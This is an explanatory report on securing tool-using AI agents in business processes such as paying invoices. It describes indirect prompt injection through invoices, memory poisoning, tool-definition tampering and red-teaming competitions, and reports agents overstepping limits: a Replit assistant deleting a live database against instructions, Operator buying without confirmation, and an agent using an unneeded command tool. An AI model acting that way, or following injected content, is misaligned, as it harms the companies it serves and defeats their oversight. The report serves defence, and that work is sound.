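# Security controls for AI agents that carry out business processes with tools

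## How an AI agent carries out a business process and where it can be attacked

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by choosing and calling tools over several steps. A tool is a function outside the model, for instance one that reads an email, searches a database or makes a payment. Companies now use agents to run routine processes such as answering customers, updating records and paying invoices. Like all business software, these agents need passwords, backups and up-to-date servers. They also need some specific security controls because a model chooses the steps while the process runs, whereas older automation follows steps that a programmer wrote in advance.

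Accounts payable, the work of checking and paying suppliers' bills, shows the difference. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes a commercial agent that watches a mailbox for PDF invoices, works out which supplier sent each one and drafts an entry for the company's accounts. A later version also compares the invoice with the purchase order, according to Dynamics Communities' *Purchase Order Matching with the Business Central Payables Agent*. Microsoft's agent stops at the draft, which a person must approve. In October 2026 BILL, Visa and Billtrust went further, announcing a live pilot in which agents start and complete payments of approved invoices through suppliers' online portals, as Bramwell reported in *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot* (2026).

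### The agent loop

Suppose a furniture maker has an accounts-payable agent with more freedom than Microsoft's. It reads invoices from email, matches them to purchase orders, looks up suppliers' bank details and schedules the payments. It has one tool for each of these jobs and a fifth for saving notes to use in later tasks.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, gives a first-hand account of how such a system runs. Bolin's subject is Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software, but the loop is the same for an agent that pays bills:

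1. A program around the model, which engineers call the harness, puts together the context: all the text the model has before it when it chooses its next step. For the furniture maker this means the company's standing instructions, the tool definitions, any notes from earlier tasks and the job in hand, which is to deal with a new email. A tool definition is the name, description and argument format that tell the model what a tool does.
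2. The model produces either a final message, which ends the task, or a tool call, which is a request to run one tool with particular arguments. Here it asks for the email.
3. The harness runs the tool.
4. The harness adds the result, in this case the text of the invoice, to the end of the context and queries the model again.
5. The model makes its next choice with the invoice in front of it. It asks for the purchase order, then for the supplier's record, and then it asks the payment tool to schedule a transfer.

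Each new prompt in Codex begins with the entire previous prompt. The harness replaces this text with a condensed version only when it grows too long. The supplier's words from the first round are therefore still in the context three rounds later, when the model writes out the payment.

By then the context may also hold two bank account numbers, one from the invoice and one from the supplier's record. The model writes the account number that is passed to the payment tool, and nothing in the loop itself makes it use the one from the record. A conventional program for the same job would always take the number from the record, so the one on the invoice would never be sent to the bank.

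### Why the same invoice can lead to different actions

To generate text, a language model gives each possible next fragment a probability, and the software samples one. Two runs of the same task can therefore produce different tool calls.

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured how much an agent's tool calls differ when it repeats a task. Six models did 19 office tasks ten times each, such as looking up contacts, booking meetings and valuing stock, for a total of 1,140 runs. The simulated tools always returned the same answer to the same call, so any variation came from the model. Yagubyan scored the similarity of tool order in each pair of runs as 1 − d/n, where d is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other and n is the length of the longer one. This score averaged 0.87, but the arguments passed to the tools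 varied more. Of all the argument values used in either run, the share used in both averaged 0.69, and only 0.52 on tasks with vague instructions.

Much of this variation was harmless in Yagubyan's tasks. Differences in arguments did not predict failure, since many of them were rewordings that the tools treated alike. Runs failed more often where the order of tools varied, with 61% correct compared with 90% where the order was stable. A search query can often be reworded without harm, but a payments agent has to get every digit of a bank account number right.

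Yagubyan's models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well behave more consistently from run to run. But in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over two years and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose. They contrast this with aviation, where regulators require flight-critical software to execute deterministically.

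A successful test proves less for an agent than for ordinary software. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) says that an agent that completes a task once may fail at the same task the next time, and recommends judging agents over repeated runs. This variability also helps attackers, who can try repeatedly. If a fraudulent invoice has a 1% chance of misleading the agent, and each attempt is independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred such invoices will succeed. An attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wants, is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts allowed.

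### Why the model cannot be relied on to tell an order from a fact

Everything in the context reaches the model as one stream of text. Labels mark some of it as the company's instructions and some as tool output, and Codex uses them to indicate how much weight each part should have. But the labels are also just text, and *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models do not track them reliably.

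The telephone network once had the same problem. It carried control signals on the same channel as callers' voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. AT&T stopped this in the 1980s by moving the commands to a separate channel, according to Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024).

Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form meant for a name or an address. Programmers can prevent this by sending the database a fixed command and passing the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs that text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre explained why this fix does not work for language models. A language model has no separate input for untrusted text, and it predicts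 the next fragment from all the text so far. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection.

Untrusted content is text from anyone who has no authority to instruct the agent, such as a supplier's invoice. Hidden instructions are commands that someone places in untrusted content to redirect the agent, an attack that researchers call indirect prompt injection. The agent needs the amount, the due date and the order number from the invoice, so the company cannot have the agent ignore it. Instead, the agent needs to use those facts without following any commands in the invoice.

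### Which controls are special to agents, and where attackers can act

A security requirement is specific to agents if it would not apply to a fixed program running the same process. Business software in general needs encryption and patching, because bank details must be encrypted whatever software handles them, and an intruder can exploit an out-of-date mail server whether a model or a script reads the mail. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six government agencies issued jointly in May 2026, lists encryption among the things to have in place before installing an agent.

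The furniture maker's system has five places where an attacker can act and where a fixed program would not need the same control, or would need only a much weaker form of it.

The invoice is the easiest point for an attacker to reach. According to Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)*, the agent imports every email that arrives in its mailbox and creates a separate task for each PDF, so anyone who knows the mailbox's address can send it a document. The control for this point is resistance to instructions hidden in the invoice. A fixed program doesn't need this control because it extracts the amount and order number and stores any command in the comments field as a comment.

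Persistent memory lets an attack take effect long after the agent reads the malicious input. This memory is information that an agent saves in one task and reads in later ones, such as a note that a supplier prefers payment on the first of the month. If a fraudulent invoice leads the agent to save a false note about a supplier's bank, the note may cause damage weeks later, when the agent handles a genuine invoice. Bad records also cause errors in fixed programs, but there they are wrong values in known fields. Because a note in plain language can affect any later choice, an agent needs a policy on what it may save.

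An agent's tools determine what it can do if it is misled. An attacker who influences the furniture maker's agent can try to make it use any of its five tools, in any order and with any arguments. If the agent is later given a sixth tool that edits suppliers' records, the attacker can try to make it use that too. A fixed program calls only the functions its programmer wrote into it, at the points the programmer chose. Limiting those functions is still good practice, but it matters much less than limiting an agent's tools.

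Tool definitions and connections are open to attack because a tool's definition is the model's only information about it. Someone who can alter the description of the purchase-order tool can influence when the agent calls it and what information the agent sends. The agent may also reach a tool belonging to another company through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for discovering and connecting to tools, and an impostor could be at the other end of the connection. A fixed program also needs to check what it is connected to, but rewriting a tool's description does not change the program's behaviour.

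The agent's credentials are the last of the five. An agent identity is the account and credentials by which other systems recognise a particular agent. An attacker who steals the credentials can access the payment system directly, without going through the model. An attacker can also mislead the agent into using the credentials on the attacker's behalf. Service accounts for ordinary programs carry the same risk of theft, but an attacker can misdirect those programs only as far as their code allows, so an agent's account needs tighter limits on what it can do.

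### Least privilege and the confused deputy

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for computers that many people share. One is least privilege: every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main reason they gave was to limit the damage from accidents and errors, rather than attacks. Least privilege also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege.

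Another of their principles, separation of privilege, requires two keys held by different people or programs, as with a bank's safe-deposit box. Accounts departments have long had one employee add new suppliers, another approve invoices and a third release the money. An agent with access to email, purchasing, accounts and payments can remove this separation by letting a single identity carry out every step. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) ranks this danger above the risk of an agent making things up.

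Excess access also matters more for an agent than for the programs of 1975. A fixed program usually doesn't use its extra permissions because nothing in its code calls for them, but an agent may. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) gave an agent running on GPT-5.1 a task that required only reading and writing files, but also gave it a tool that could run any command on the computer. The agent used this more powerful tool in four of ten runs, though nobody was attacking it. Ten runs are too few to estimate the rate reliably, but they show that the behaviour occurs.

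Least privilege limits how much authority a program gets, but a program can still use legitimate authority for the wrong person. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates this problem with a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and Tymshare's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

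The customer had no right to access that file, but the compiler did and used that right on the customer's behalf. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to keep them separate. The code was correct when it was written and became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. Hardy's remedy was to replace file names with capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. Customers could then give the compiler only the access they already had.

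Like the compiler, the furniture maker's agent has authority that the people supplying its input lack. It can pay on the company's behalf, and it takes details from suppliers who cannot. A dishonest supplier could exploit this without hiding an instruction in the invoice. Tymshare's customer supplied only a file name, and a supplier could similarly misdirect a payment by entering a false account number in the usual place on the form. The Tymshare case also suggests that upgrades can introduce risk, since an agent that is safe with four tools may become unsafe when someone adds a fifth.

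The two cases differ in whether the flaw can be fixed. Tymshare's programmers could change the compiler to specify which authority it was using for each file. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because no comparable change to the model would keep the supplier's text and the company's instructions apart. David C therefore concludes that designers should try to reduce the likelihood and impact of such confusion.

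### Attacks and unprompted mistakes

Agents also do damage without an attacker. Rabanser and colleagues cite an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which made a purchase without asking its user to confirm it, as it should have. The furniture maker's agent might pay an invoice twice because the supplier sent a reminder. In the payment log, this could look much like fraud, because both would appear as valid calls from a valid account.

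An agent makes mistakes on whatever invoices happen to arrive, so a company can estimate how often from a representative sample of past work. An attacker, by contrast, chooses the input for its effect, aims at the most valuable action within reach and tries again after a failure. A low error rate on ordinary invoices is therefore weak evidence that the agent resists attacks, and Rabanser and colleagues deliberately leave attacks out of their measurements. Only some controls address both problems. Giving the agent fewer tools and narrower credentials limits the loss from mistakes and attacks alike, but training the model to resist hidden instructions does not stop the agent from paying an invoice twice.

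## Three views on what should protect the process

Security agencies, AI developers and researchers mostly agree on which controls a company could put around an agent, but they disagree about which control the company should rely on when the others fail and how much it can safely let an agent do.

Three views are common. Supporters of cautious adoption want companies to extend their existing security practice and give agents only modest tasks. Supporters of robust models expect better training and filters that look for attacks to lower the risk enough for valuable work. Supporters of containment assume that someone will eventually mislead the model, so they want limits that hold even when that happens. The views overlap, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has published statements of two of them.

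### Cautious adoption

The most authoritative statement of this view is the guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate issued on 1 May 2026 with five other agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies argue that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems, since an agent runs on hardware and software, communicates over networks and faces many of the same threats as other connected systems. They therefore want organisations to handle AI security within their existing frameworks, which already cover access, monitoring and incident response.

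The guidance describes an invented company that gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An intruder breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's access and approves payments, while the logs look normal. A security team that examined only the model would miss most of this, because the weak points are a badly protected tool and an account with too much access.

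The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. These restrictions can limit the damage from each failure, even when a company cannot tell how often its agent will fail. One reason for such caution is that nobody can yet measure an agent's security well. According to the agencies, small changes in wording can shift the results of existing tests, and the tests capture only part of what happens in real use.

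Until testing and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to expect agents to behave unexpectedly and to put the ability to contain and undo damage ahead of efficiency gains. In accounts payable, this favours an agent that only drafts entries, like Microsoft's, because staff can delete a wrong draft but a company may never recover a payment to a fraudster. The agencies also suggest considering alternatives to an agent, including cutting back or dropping a process that adds little value.

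Low-risk tasks can be hard to identify. The agencies tell organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but likelihood is hard to estimate if tests are as weak as the agencies say. They also acknowledge that agents already support mission-critical work in defence and critical infrastructure. Some of their advice, such as requiring a person's approval for high-impact actions, would be of little use if every organisation kept to low-risk tasks. The restriction to low-risk tasks seems meant for the present, since the agencies also describe how organisations can widen an agent's access in stages as they gain experience.

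### The OWASP list and NIST's planned overlays

A company that follows this advice needs to know which risks to look for and which controls to apply. OWASP, an international community that publishes free guidance on software security, released a list of the risks, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, in December 2025 (OWASP, 2025). More than 100 specialists contributed, and the reviewers included people from the Alan Turing Institute and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) explain that they and their colleagues designed the entries to address risks that real incidents had exposed.

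| Risk on the OWASP list | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Hidden instructions or other planted content redirect the agent |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way |
| Identity and privilege abuse | An attacker exploits the agent's credentials or the authority that others have passed to it |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A tool or other outside component is malicious or compromised |
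| Unexpected code execution | The agent runs harmful code |
| Memory and context poisoning | False entries in stored information distort later decisions |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges or alters messages between agents |
| Cascading failures | One error spreads through connected systems |
| Human–agent trust exploitation | A convincing explanation leads a person to approve a harmful action |
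| Rogue agents | The agent's behaviour departs from its purpose |

Goal hijack, tool misuse, identity abuse, supply chain weaknesses and memory poisoning match the five places where an attacker can reach the furniture maker's agent. The other entries matter more for agents that write code or work in groups, for the staff who approve an agent's work, and for agents that go wrong without an attacker. The categories are not clear-cut, since Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite the Replit assistant that deleted a database as an example of a rogue agent, while Rabanser and colleagues discuss the deletion as a reliability failure.

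The OWASP document also promotes least agency, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as giving agents only as much autonomy as they need for safe, bounded tasks. This differs from least privilege, which limits what an agent can access. If the furniture maker's agent needs the payment tool to do its job, least privilege would allow it that tool, perhaps with a spending limit. Under least agency, the company would also consider whether the agent needs to decide when to pay. A fixed program could release each payment on its due date once the agent had matched the invoice to an order.

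OWASP recommends least agency alongside least privilege as a defence against tool misuse, according to Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. It also pairs least agency with strong observability, which HUMAN Security's *The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025) explains as being able to see what an agent is doing, why, and with which tools and identities. HUMAN Security sells a product for monitoring agents, so it has an interest in promoting observability, but its argument for combining the two is sound. Monitoring alone doesn't prevent harm, but a company needs it to detect the harm that agents still do despite restrictions.

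Official controls for agents are less advanced. NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a large catalogue of security and privacy controls, written mainly for US federal agencies. An overlay is a selection of those controls adapted to one kind of system. In August 2025 NIST published a concept paper on overlays for AI, with proposed versions for single agents and for several agents working together. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* announced that the work would build on existing resources and frameworks, an approach the six agencies also advise.

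NIST had not published either agent overlay, even as a draft, by 2 December 2026. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, then had only the concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI (models that classify or forecast). NIST had renamed the project in October because an executive order required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", but the proposed use cases stayed the same. For now, a company that wants to apply the catalogue to an agent has to choose and adapt the controls itself.

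### Robust models

The case for relying on better models starts with what a company loses by limiting agents to modest tasks. Anthropic, in its account of how Claude Opus 4.5 resists hidden instructions, points out that an agent must act on its user's behalf and work with the user's data to be really useful. Anthropic wants agents to handle high-value tasks without significant risk from such attacks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) sets a similar goal for the agent in OpenAI's web browser, which users should be able to trust "the way you'd trust a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend".

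The comparison with a colleague matters to the argument because companies let accounts staff read emails from strangers and pay bills, although fraudsters sometimes deceive them. Employers train these staff, limit what they can do and accept the remaining risk. If a model fell for fewer tricks than an experienced clerk, it would be hard to explain why the clerk could do the job and the model could not. In OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), Shadwell and Spânu predict that a "maximally intelligent" model will eventually resist manipulation better than a person, although they add that using one will not always be feasible or worth the cost.

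The comparison is imperfect because a fraudster who learns to fool one clerk still has to fool the next, while an attack that works on a popular model may work at every company that uses it.

Developers also have advantages over attackers. OpenAI can see the inner workings of its models, knows its own defences and has a great deal of computing power to search for attacks before anyone else finds them. The company hopes that repeatedly finding and fixing weaknesses will make attacks steadily harder and more expensive. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) extends this reasoning and argues that current models can help make later ones more robust, so that security improves along with capability. If that is right, a judgement about what agents can safely do may soon be out of date.

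Neither company promises complete protection. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that hidden instructions, like online scams, are unlikely ever to be fully "solved", and that by nature they make firm guarantees difficult. Anthropic called them "far from a solved problem" and said that no browser agent is immune. Both companies sell agents, so these admissions are more persuasive than their optimism about future models. Their case depends on the remaining risk becoming small enough to accept, but neither says how small it must be before a business could let an agent pay invoices unattended.

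### Containment

Supporters of containment also accept that attacks will sometimes succeed, and conclude that safety must not depend on the model's judgement. In the National Cyber Security Centre's post on hidden instructions, David C recommends judging a system by its worst case, which means asking what an attacker could do with direct access to each tool the agent can call.

The designer should then restrict the agent's actions with safeguards that do not use a language model and are deterministic, meaning they always give the same answer to the same input. For example, a payment system could refuse any account number missing from the supplier's record, however persuasive the invoice was and whichever model had read it. The company can test this rule in advance without predicting what attackers will write. David C is much less confident in filters that block known attack phrases, because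 an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways, and warns companies about products that claim to "stop" such attacks.

David C also describes a simple rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to those of that person. A supplier can send the furniture maker an invoice but cannot make the company pay it, so an agent that had read the invoice could not pay it either. The company would need a separate component to make the payment. The rule resembles Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy. It also shows that containment can conflict with the furniture maker's wish to have one agent do the whole job.

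David C credits Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, with one of the first major publications on preventing these attacks through design. Their 2025 paper presents CaMeL, a design meant to protect an agent even when attackers can mislead its model. A later section describes the design.

David C also sees a reason for urgency in the history of SQL injection. Researchers described the weakness in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after many unprotected websites had started using databases. Safer defaults became normal only after a decade of breaches. Companies are now adding language models to most kinds of software, and David C fears a similar wave of breaches if they do so without planning for hidden instructions.

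Containment can lead a company to turn down a task. David C says that if the company cannot tolerate the risk that remains after all these measures, the task may not be a good use for a language model. The six agencies would keep agents away from sensitive work in general, but a supporter of containment could accept an agent that handles payments if the limits around it made the worst outcome tolerable.

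### Claims that an agent cannot check

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, raise an objection to both robust models and containment. They describe an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the head of the department has approved it. Whether the agent should pay depends on whether the approval is real, which the agent cannot determine from the email's text. The email may contain no suspicious command, so a model trained to look for hidden instructions may find none. A rule that makes the agent disregard every claim in an email will block true approvals as well as false ones.

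Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian build on this with a more general argument, which they describe as informal. An attacker can always supply a false fact that would make the requested action appropriate if it were true, and an agent that cannot check the fact cannot tell the attack from a legitimate request. Even if the agent gets all the facts right, an attacker can influence its judgement of what is reasonable, for instance by writing that an important client has been waiting for days and may leave. They conclude that no fixed policy can block every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests.

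The argument depends on the agent lacking evidence when it decides, but a company can often provide that evidence. It can keep approvals in a system that outsiders cannot write to, and have the agent look there. If an invoice gives a new bank account, someone can telephone the supplier on a number already on file. These checks take time and money, but with them the company does not have to choose between believing every claim and rejecting every claim. The argument also leaves out how many legitimate requests a rule would block. The number may be small for invoices, which mostly follow a set pattern, but it is likely to be much larger for an assistant that handles all of a manager's email.

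Cautious adoption has a similar problem, because a person who approves the agent's work can also believe a false claim. That person has more ways to check the claim, but needs time to use them.

### Where the views meet and where they part

Most of these organisations recommend several layers of protection. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise against relying on a single mechanism, and their advice includes filters, special training for models and limits on access. David C accepts techniques that make attacks less likely to work, and wants companies to log failed tool calls because these may reveal someone still refining an attack.

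The developers have also moved towards containment. In March 2026 OpenAI compared an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so it uses other systems to cap what the worker can give away. OpenAI recommends designing agents the same way, so that manipulation does limited damage even when it succeeds. The following month, Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) warned that the company's safeguards are no guarantee even in combination, and urged customers to think carefully about the tools, data and permissions they give an agent.

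Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, advises restricting the agent's surroundings first and steering the model's behaviour second, because protection within the model will never be fully effective. But it adds that when such restrictions are unavailable, "the model layer has to pick up the slack". Supporters of robust models and supporters of containment therefore still disagree about whether a good enough model should do some of the work for which nobody can write adequate limits in advance.

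Suppose a regular supplier's invoice arrives with a new bank account number. Under cautious adoption, the agent would draft the entry and an employee would decide whether to pay, so the employee would be the final safeguard. If the company relied on a robust model, the agent would detect the change and judge whether it was suspicious. Under containment, the payment system would reject the new number, whatever the agent concluded, until someone had updated the supplier's record by another route. A careful company might do all three, but it would still have to decide which it could do without on a busy day, when the employee has two hundred drafts to approve and the supplier is asking for its money.

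The sharper disagreement is about which tasks to give an agent. The six agencies advise keeping to low-risk tasks. In the same month as they published that advice, Anthropic argued that as agents become able to do the work of a person or a whole team, companies lose more by not using them, and that this strongly favours adoption as long as companies can make the products safe. Its developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company says it would have rejected without discussion a year earlier. The positions differ partly because Anthropic builds the model and employs specialists to contain it, while the agencies are also writing for organisations that buy an agent from someone else and have to trust much of what the seller tells them.

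Six questions divide the three views:

1. **Can a model be trained to ignore instructions hidden in what it reads?** The case for robust models depends on the answer, and on whether the results hold against attackers who adapt.
2. **Can rules outside the model contain an agent that has been misled?** Supporters of containment need rules that stop serious harm and still let the agent do useful work.
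3. **Which tools should an agent have, and which actions need approval?** Approval is central to cautious adoption, but people who see too many requests may stop reading them.
4. **Can a company trust tool descriptions and connections?** A tool that another company runs can change after the buyer has checked it.
5. **What should an agent be allowed to remember?** Saved information makes an agent more useful, and it can also carry an attack from one task into the next.
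6. **Whose authority should an agent act with?** It could have an identity and permissions of its own, or borrow those of the person it works for.

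## Can a model be trained to ignore instructions hidden in what it reads?

Training has made models much harder to mislead. In several tests from 2026, the best of them resisted more than 99% of single attempts, but not all. Whether that is good enough for an agent that pays invoices depends on how often an attacker can try and whether the model is weak on the company's own process.

The defences in this section all rely on a model's judgement. Developers train the agent's model to rank instructions by their source and train it against automated attackers. They also add classifiers, which are separate models that label content or actions as safe or suspicious.

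### Ranking instructions by source

OpenAI calls this ranking the instruction hierarchy. The instructions of the company that sets up the agent outrank those of the person using it, and text that arrives through a tool has no authority to give orders. Developers train the model on conflicts between these levels and reward it for following the higher one. Suppose the furniture maker's standing instruction is to pay only the accounts in its suppliers' records. Under the hierarchy, neither an employee telling the agent to hurry nor a line in a supplier's invoice could override that instruction.

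OpenAI tests two kinds of attack on the ranking of instructions. In a direct attack, the user tries to override instructions of higher rank. In an indirect attack, the instructions are hidden in material the model reads. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests, states that the model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 99.79% of indirect ones. The model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, resisted 96.23% of the indirect attacks.

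Direct attacks therefore succeeded against Astra about 0.01% of the time and indirect attacks about 0.21%, roughly twenty times as often. The gap was wider for GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Only the indirect figure matters for the furniture maker, because a supplier who sends an invoice is not the agent's user.

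The two tests use different attacks, so these ratios do not measure difficulty exactly. A plausible reason for the gap is that it is unusual for a user to tell an agent to disregard the company's instructions, whereas an invoice is itself a request for the agent to do something. The model therefore has to work out which parts of the invoice to act on. Ye and colleagues also found that models do not reliably track the labels that mark each text's rank.

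Figures for one model may not hold for others in the same family. GPT-6 Sol also scored 99.99% on direct attacks but only 97.13% on indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If OpenAI used the same indirect test for both models, GPT-6 Sol fails it about fourteen times as often as Astra. A company should therefore look up the figure for the model its agent runs on.

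### Training against an automated attacker

A model can learn to resist only the kinds of attack its developer thinks to include in training. Developers find these attacks by red-teaming, or attacking their own systems to discover weaknesses. People do this well but slowly, so OpenAI has spent several years building models that can red-team.

One obstacle is specific to hidden instructions. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), from OpenAI, points out that an attacker may want an agent to do anything its user does not want. No single automatic grader can recognise every such success, and without a grader a developer cannot reward the attacking model's successes. OpenAI's solution was to generate the rewards automatically.

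The current version is GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026. OpenAI trains it with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards for the results it achieves. The process works as follows:

1. OpenAI sets up a realistic scenario and specifies what GPT-Red can control, such as the body of an email, part of a file or the output of a tool. It also specifies what counts as a successful attack.
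2. GPT-Red writes an attack, observes how the defending model responds and tries again.
3. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack succeeds. The defending models earn theirs for resisting the attack and also completing the task they were given.
4. OpenAI trains both sides at once, so as the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied attacks.

Defenders must complete their task because an agent that refused to read any email would resist every attack but would fail to pay any bills. OpenAI says it also tested GPT-5.6 for unnecessary refusals and found that its ordinary abilities were unaffected.

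OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and had used attacks from earlier, weaker versions to train every production model since GPT-5.3. One of these early versions found a type of direct attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but succeeds less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The Hacker News (2026) reported that GPT-Red's sample scenarios include fraudulent payment instructions and attempts to turn off two-factor authentication, so the training covers at least some of what could go wrong in an accounts department. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases because criminals could use it too.

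The low failure rate on GPT-Red's direct attacks is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-5.6 Sol trained on attacks from the same source. A company needs to know whether the model also resists attackers it did not train against, and outside tests are more informative about that.

### Classifiers that screen content and actions

Developers can also use other models to check what the agent reads and does. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes two. Probes inspect the result of each tool call before the agent acts on it and flag content that looks like a hidden instruction. In some products, a classifier also examines the agent's own tool calls and blocks those that seem dangerous. Anthropic calls the combination auto mode.

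For the furniture maker, a probe would examine the invoice text after the email tool returned it, and the classifier would examine the payment request just before the payment tool ran. The classifier estimates whether the call is dangerous and can be wrong, unlike a policy check, which is a program that allows or refuses each call by fixed rules.

Such safeguards have varied widely in how much they help. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* gives results for an attacker with 100 attempts in each test environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 8.0% of attacks succeeded, compared with 7.6% with the company's older safeguards and 1.4% with its improved ones. In the coding tests for Opus 5, probes reduced successful attempts from 0.56% to 0.18%. They made little difference when the agent operated a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, and in one configuration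 the rate rose slightly, which Anthropic attributes to noise.

Anthropic argues that an attack on auto mode must defeat two layers independently, since one examines what comes in and the other what goes out. If each layer missed one attack in ten and their misses were unrelated, only one in a hundred would get past both. But the misses may well be related. An invoice with a false account number but no command contains nothing for the input probe to flag, and the payment that follows looks like any other. Both layers could miss it, and a company that multiplied their error rates would then greatly underestimate how many attacks get past both.

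### The public competition of March 2026

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reported the results of a large public test in March. Gray Swan, which develops tools for attacking and evaluating AI systems, ran the test over three weeks with a $40,000 prize pool. The UK AI Security Institute and several developers sponsored it, and the paper's co-authors include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

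The 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. The agent used tools for work such as finance, healthcare and online sales in 18 scenarios, wrote software in 15, and operated a computer through the screen in 8. The participant could write one piece of content that the agent would read, such as part of an email. An attack succeeded if the agent took a particular harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, left no sign of it in its final message to the user. In one scenario, a person asked an agent to check for urgent emails. A successful attack made the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

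Participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. No model resisted every attack, and the success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates count every attempt, but participants could try an attack several times before asking for a verdict. They asked for one only 67,634 times, and about 13% of those requests succeeded.

Some strategies in the competition worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against several families of models, so an attacker may not have to start again for each target. Successes also rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, which suggests that participants were not running out of weaknesses to find. More capable models were not reliably more robust. This offers little support so far for Shadwell and Spânu's prediction that a highly intelligent model will eventually resist manipulation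 better than a person, although most of the models in the competition date from 2025.

Participants had some advantages over an outsider writing to a company's mailbox. They could see the whole conversation up to that point and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable these agents are to a single message, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. But participants also had to hide the harmful action, whereas a fraudster who needs only one payment to go through might not care whether the agent mentions it afterwards.

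The upper bound also depends on the attackers' skill. OpenAI used GPT-Red to attack GPT-5.1 in a copy of the competition's environments. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants. The competition therefore shows what several hundred people could do in a few weeks, and a well-funded attacker with a good automated tool might do much better.

All of these attacks used content that an agent reads during a single task, so the rates do not cover instructions placed in tool definitions or persistent memory.

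### What the developers report

Gray Swan has since turned the competition into a benchmark with new scenarios. Anthropic used a version with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which Gray Swan and its partners had selected because they worked against several models. The attacks' aims include stealing or destroying data and making unintended payments. With no safeguards around the model, an attacker had a 0.2% chance of succeeding against Claude Opus 5 in one attempt and a 2.0% chance within fifteen. For Claude Opus 4.8, the chances were 0.5% and 5.5%.

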